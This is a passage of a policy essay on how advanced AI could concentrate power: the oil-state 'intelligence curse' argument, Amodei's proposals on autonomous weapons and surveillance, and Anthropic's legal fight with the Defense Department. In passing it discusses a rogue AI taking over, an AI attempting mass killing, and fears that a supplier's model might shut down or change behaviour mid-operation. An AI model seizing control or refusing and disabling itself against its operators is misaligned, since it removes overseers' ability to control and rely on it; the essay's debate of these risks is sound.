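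Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a person, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine quote this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and armed drones to remove that threat. They conclude that dictatorships would succumb to the intelligence curse and that democracy is probably necessary for escaping it.

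Venezuela, which they list as a rentier state but don't discuss further, is a closer example of an elected leader entrenching himself. It held competitive elections for four decades while relying largely on oil revenue. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and when workers at the state oil company joined a strike against him in late 2002, output collapsed. He dismissed about 18,000 of them, regained control of the company's revenue, and later won a referendum that abolished presidential term limits. Oil workers could at least hurt him by striking, which would be much harder if machines ran the wells. But years of low oil prices had discredited the older parties before Chávez arrived, so the government's independence from taxpayers doesn't explain everything.

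Oil-rich states show that a government can survive without taxing its people much, and this probably helps some authoritarian rulers stay in office. But their experience can't establish that a rich, established democracy would collapse if AI made it richer. Much of the evidence is about whether dictatorships become democracies rather than whether democracies break down.

Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil, because it won't run out and could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers. That seems right if AI can replace all these people, but then the oil states are a poor guide to how bad things would get. Governments may also get less income from AI than the comparison implies, because several companies can build similar models and undercut each other, whereas nobody can copy an oil field. If competition made AI cheap, much of the gain would go to the people and businesses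 using it.

### Spreading AI or locking it down

Drago and Laine want to avert catastrophes, spread AI widely and democratize institutions. To help avert a pandemic, for example, they want companies that make synthetic DNA to use AI to estimate whether an order could produce a dangerous new pathogen. In 2025, screening was voluntary and mostly covered known pathogens.

To diffuse AI, they want models that each closely follow one user's wishes. In the long run, each person might have AI agents that earn money using that person's judgement and local knowledge, and the state would tax the person's income. This is clever because it would make the state depend on taxing citizens again. But if the agents could earn almost as much without their owners, citizens would be more like shareholders than workers and would need the state to protect their property.

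Among their measures for democratizing institutions, making courts and legislatures faster bears most directly on elected leaders. They warn that an executive using AI could act so much faster than everyone else that it became "the sole and unchecked arbiter". If a court takes two years to rule against an unlawful programme, it may be too late to undo the damage.

People who fear AI catastrophes often propose putting the technology under the control of one government project or international body, which is the opposite of diffusion. *The Intelligence Curse* calls locking down the AI companies and centralising the technology "the most likely way to trigger the intelligence curse". Whoever ran such a project would control further technical progress and most of the economy, and might never give up that control. Drago and Laine think these plans are politically impossible now but could pass after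 a terrorist attack or an AI system's attempt at mass killing. They suspect that powers granted in a crisis would outlast it. The AI Futures Project's 2040 proposal also carries some of this risk, despite its openness.

The main objection to spreading AI widely is that doing so could be reckless. AI able to automate the whole economy could also do every job in a chemical plant, a drug company or an arms factory, so by the time it threatened everyone's livelihood, it would also be able to help a small group kill millions of people.

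Drago and Laine agree about the danger, so they put averting catastrophes first. They favour many imperfect layers of defence, such as DNA screening, monitoring sewage for new diseases and more secure software, so that an attacker would have to get past all of them. They also argue that a rogue AI would find it harder to take over a world where many others had capable AI, unless it could improve itself extremely fast. If governments don't build the defences, they expect a disaster to cause centralisation anyway.

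This answers the objection only if the defences are ready in time. Publishing a model takes an afternoon, but fitting public buildings with equipment that kills airborne germs, which the essays also propose, would take years. The essays don't say clearly what to do if AI becomes dangerous before the defences exist. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* argues for a balance, less drastic than full decentralisation, in which no small group can dominate the rest and individuals can't easily harm thousands of people. That probably means letting several organisations, but not the general public, have the most dangerous capabilities. Somebody would still have to choose the organisations, and a president would be well placed to influence the choice.

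### A few years to prepare

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that "powerful actors", meaning states, companies and bureaucracies, might abandon ordinary people simply by responding to incentives, without any single villain. Drago gave a more dramatic version in a September 2025 interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)*. In his story, a graduate in 2030 can't find a first job. Income tax supplies about half of American federal revenue, so unemployment drains the budget just as more people need help. A basic income follows but is too small, and by 2040 many people have no work.

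By then a few companies have grown very powerful and don't want governments making demands of them. Drago thinks the unrest would give somebody a chance to overturn the existing order, democratically or not, and cites the coup research by Davidson and colleagues. So economic decline could lead to a seizure of power, by weakening the public and its institutions enough for a coup to succeed. Drago also said that America's institutions are not in as good a condition as Norway's were, and that withstanding full automation would take stronger institutions than withstanding oil did.

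He called cheap, widely available AI necessary but not sufficient for escaping the curse. He has a commercial interest in this view because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing private AI models tailored to individual users.

The essays predict slower AI progress than AI 2027 does, with robots as a bottleneck and more companies and countries sharing the lead. In April 2025 their authors thought people working with AI would outperform AI alone for at least a few years. Their reasons included AI's poor performance on long tasks and the success of a coding tool that kept a human in charge. That evidence is now much weaker. By January 2026, Amodei was reporting that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI, and he expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

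Drago and Laine want employers to need people for as long as possible, so they favor building tools that help workers instead of replacing them. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. And they want governments to prepare now for citizens who can't earn a living, perhaps with a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies and pays everyone a fixed percentage, or with a constitutional duty to meet basic needs. A good reason to start early is that citizens can still go on strike if the government refuses.

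## Can a democracy arm itself with AI and stay free?

Losing their economic leverage would weaken citizens slowly. Amodei also fears that a democratic government could weaken them faster by turning AI weapons and surveillance on them. Yet he wants democracies to have much of this technology, because he thinks they can't otherwise defend themselves against autocracies. He has a financial interest in the question, since Anthropic sells its Claude models to the American government.

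### Four tools and four suspects

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists four ways AI could help someone seize or keep power. The first is fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. The second is surveillance by an AI that could read everyone's messages and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never said so. The third is propaganda from AI companions that have learned about their users over years. The fourth is strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck", named after the Prussian statesman, which would work out how best to use the other three.

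The evidence for some of these uses of AI is much better than for others. China already uses AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs, and current models are good at reading huge amounts of text. But most of the drones in Ukraine were not fully autonomous when Amodei wrote. As evidence on propaganda, he cites people who have developed delusions or romantic attachments while talking to chatbots. That shows AI can strongly affect some people, but a government would need to move most of the population towards a particular ideology, which is different and probably harder.

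Amodei ranks the possible culprits by their access to AI, their existing political power and their history of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it runs a surveillance state and China is second only to the United States in AI. Democracies competitive in AI come second. Other non-democratic countries with large data centres come third, because their governments could seize the centres even if foreign companies built them. AI companies come fourth. They have the expertise and could manipulate millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Amodei admits that assessing his own industry is awkward, and readers may reasonably wonder whether it belongs last. But he also places the United States, his company's most important government customer, higher on the list than most dictatorships.

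### Why arm a government that might abuse its power?

Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI can stop hostile drones, cyberattacks and propaganda. Whoever leads in AI can use it to build the next generation of AI, so a small lead could become impossible to overcome. He isn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter an attacker, because AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment when a nuclear threat made sense.

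A democracy might need AI against foreign enemies, but that would not protect citizens from their own government. Amodei writes that even if several rival powers had equally good AI, each could still repress its own population, which would have none. Democracies have laws against using the army on their own citizens, such as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the American military's role in law enforcement. They also rely on soldiers and officials refusing to break those laws. Amodei's main fear about AI weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

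His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". He applies it to conversations in public places. He thinks the American government could probably record all of them without violating the Constitution. Until now this has been pointless, because too many people would be needed to listen to the recordings. If 300 million people each talked in public for an hour a day, it would take more than 37 million listeners working eight-hour shifts. AI could transcribe and analyse everything, then estimate how loyal most citizens were. His rule forbids this even if it is legal, because autocracies keep track of their citizens' loyalty.

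The rule is less helpful for weapons. A democracy's drone army would look much like an autocracy's, with the important difference being who could stop it. Amodei therefore rejects domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI, which have legitimate defensive uses, but only with great care and oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive.

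### From warnings to laws

In January, Amodei supported stronger civil-liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, but said little about what they should contain. By June he was more specific, making four proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

He wants autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officers. A court or legal review panel might hold an "off switch", or developers might train the systems to recognise and obey legitimate oversight. He would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country, ideally by the police as well as the army. He would close the "data broker loophole", which lets government agencies buy information that Americans have given to private companies and analyse it in bulk. He would also give anyone facing a prosecution, regulatory penalty or similar government action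 the right to use AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case.

The off switch is the most original of these. American courts largely depend on the executive branch to enforce their rulings, so a switch would give judges more direct power than they have now. But it would work only if the executive couldn't quietly disconnect it, and a foreign enemy would try to trigger it. The ban on domestic use is simpler, and people would probably notice armed drones over their own cities.

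The other two proposals have larger gaps. Equal access to AI would help a defendant in court, but not someone who never learns the government is keeping a file on them. Closing the data-broker loophole wouldn't stop the street-corner recordings, because the government would collect those itself. None of the four proposals deals with propaganda, although it is one of Amodei's two absolute limits.

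### Anthropic and the Defense Department

When Amodei published these proposals, his company, Anthropic, was already in court over two similar limits. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

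In autumn 2025 the Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Department's head, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

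Amodei refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He said that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, argued in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Michael later added that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. If so, the Department had a legitimate complaint, because a commander under attack may not have time to call the company.

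Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without human supervision, and that Congress hadn't written the surveillance laws with AI in mind. The reliability argument is a narrower objection to autonomous weapons than the one in Amodei's essay, since a better model could overcome it. Amodei also offered to help the Department switch to another supplier. In its complaint, Anthropic says the Department had previously agreed to the same two limits.

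Anthropic also gave evidence that it can't see what the Department asks Claude, and can't alter a model or shut it down after delivery. That is a good answer to the fear of sabotage, but it exposes a weakness in Anthropic's position, because the limits existed only in a contract and Anthropic would probably not have known if the Department had broken them.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had denied it a fair process. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, just after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Government agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. But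 Lin said the Department was free to choose a different supplier.

Four weeks later a federal appeals court in Washington reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation under another law. The judges upheld it two to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously the possibility that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that one of the majority judges had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But that is a reason for caution about every company's models, and the government had conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other companies'.

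On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to reconsider. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warned that the Pentagon could punish American companies for refusing its demands. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, 2026, in DefenseScoop). As of 20 November the full court had not decided whether to take the case, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would.

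The Department didn't wait for the courts. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that it was rapidly moving its classified work to other models. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns.

A company's refusal is a weaker safeguard than a soldier's. One officer's refusal can stop an order that needs ten officers, but a government that needs only one AI supplier can turn to another company if the first refuses. If five companies could do the work and each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, there would be a 67% chance that at least one accepted. So buying from several suppliers makes it harder for one company to control the army, but it also makes it easier for the government to get around a refusal.

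Seeing the government punish Anthropic might make other companies more willing to comply, or it might anger their employees. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, two of its main competitors. If enough skilled staff refused to do certain work, the government couldn't solve its problem by changing suppliers, at least until AI could replace the staff.

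### Who should set the limits?

Hegseth's point about unelected executives deserves an answer even if his punishment of Anthropic was unlawful. Voters can't remove Amodei the way they can remove a president. If his company is allowed to withhold AI from the army because it fears for democracy, another company could do the same because its owner dislikes the party in power.

One reply is that refusing to sell something isn't the same as governing. The Department could buy from somebody else, and did. This is persuasive while several companies have similar models, but much less so if one company has a much better one. A company whose AI the army couldn't do without would have real power over military policy, whatever the terms of its contract.

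A better reply is that Congress should decide, which the June proposals would allow. Amodei writes that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. But he complains that AI can go from a toy to something smarter than any human expert in the years Congress can take to act. Until Congress acts, "all lawful uses" would include anything it hasn't yet thought to forbid. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT also argue, in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026), that existing law is inadequate when the government combines its data collection with AI. A contract is a poor substitute for a law, but it was one of the few limits available.

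Critics can also doubt Anthropic's motives. Michael's memo accused the company of using the negotiations for publicity, and a reputation for principle can attract customers and employees. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute. Lin replied that her earlier order had suspended the penalties. According to the company's unrebutted evidence, the penalties would otherwise have cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, a large loss to risk for publicity.

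Still, a company can make a sincere decision that also suits its business. Much of what Amodei recommends would help Anthropic, including more military AI for democracies and fewer chips for its Chinese competitors. This is a good reason to want support for his claims from people who don't sell AI, though it doesn't make him wrong.

### The power to block a model

In the June essay, Amodei also proposes letting the government block or reverse the release of an AI model after outside experts test it. This power could make political abuse easier. In January he mostly wanted companies to be open about their safety tests, but by June he thought AI had become dangerous enough to need a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. The experts would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated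 research that could make the other three worse.

Amodei would restrict this power to those four risks and wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but the essay doesn't say what the protection should be, which is a serious omission. A president who wanted to punish a company could decide that its model was too hard to control, then approve a similar one from a friendlier company. Nobody yet has a test for loss of control as clear as the tests for whether a wing will break, so the government would have plenty of room for judgement. The appeals court's decision also suggests that judges may not look very closely when the government says national security is at stake.

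Independent testers would help, but only if the president couldn't choose or dismiss them. Amodei would let the government run the tests or authorise private organisations to run them, and either arrangement would give the government some influence over the results. Giving every company the same tests and publishing the reasons for each decision would make favouritism easier to spot, as would a quick appeal to a court with the technical staff to check the evidence.

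But if the government can't block any model, company executives will decide whether to sell one that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Giving the government some power to block models therefore seems worth the risk, but Congress should write the safeguards into the same law, because a president who already had the power would have little reason to sign them later.

### Why not slow down?

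Amodei calls stopping or substantially slowing AI development "fundamentally untenable", though it is an obvious response if the technology is this dangerous in anybody's hands. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast. If every democracy stopped, he says, autocracies would continue, because the economic and military rewards are enormous and nobody could enforce an agreement.

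He does want to slow autocracies down by denying them advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Democracies could then use part of their lead to build AI more carefully. He thinks this could gain a few years at most, since China would eventually make its own chips.

Amodei's claim about enforcement is the most doubtful part of his argument. Export controls work because advanced chips are scarce and hard to make, which would also help inspectors verify a slowdown, as the AI Futures Project proposes. But the United States and its allies would need China's consent to inspect its data centres, which they don't need to stop selling it chips. Amodei may be right that China would never agree, but his essay gives only reasons to expect that, and no evidence from an attempt to negotiate.

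He thinks there is little time to find out. In January he wrote that AI better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one to two years away, and he gave a similar estimate in June. He also worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. He still regards the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, so he wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips, defends its members and keeps the technology from its adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like the ones he proposes for the United States, to guard against the second danger on his list.

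Amodei would also let each member keep full authority over its own affairs, so it is unclear what would happen if the American government broke the rules. The other members would have some leverage, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce them. But cutting off the United States would weaken the coalition's strongest member against China, and an American president would know that the others were reluctant to do it.
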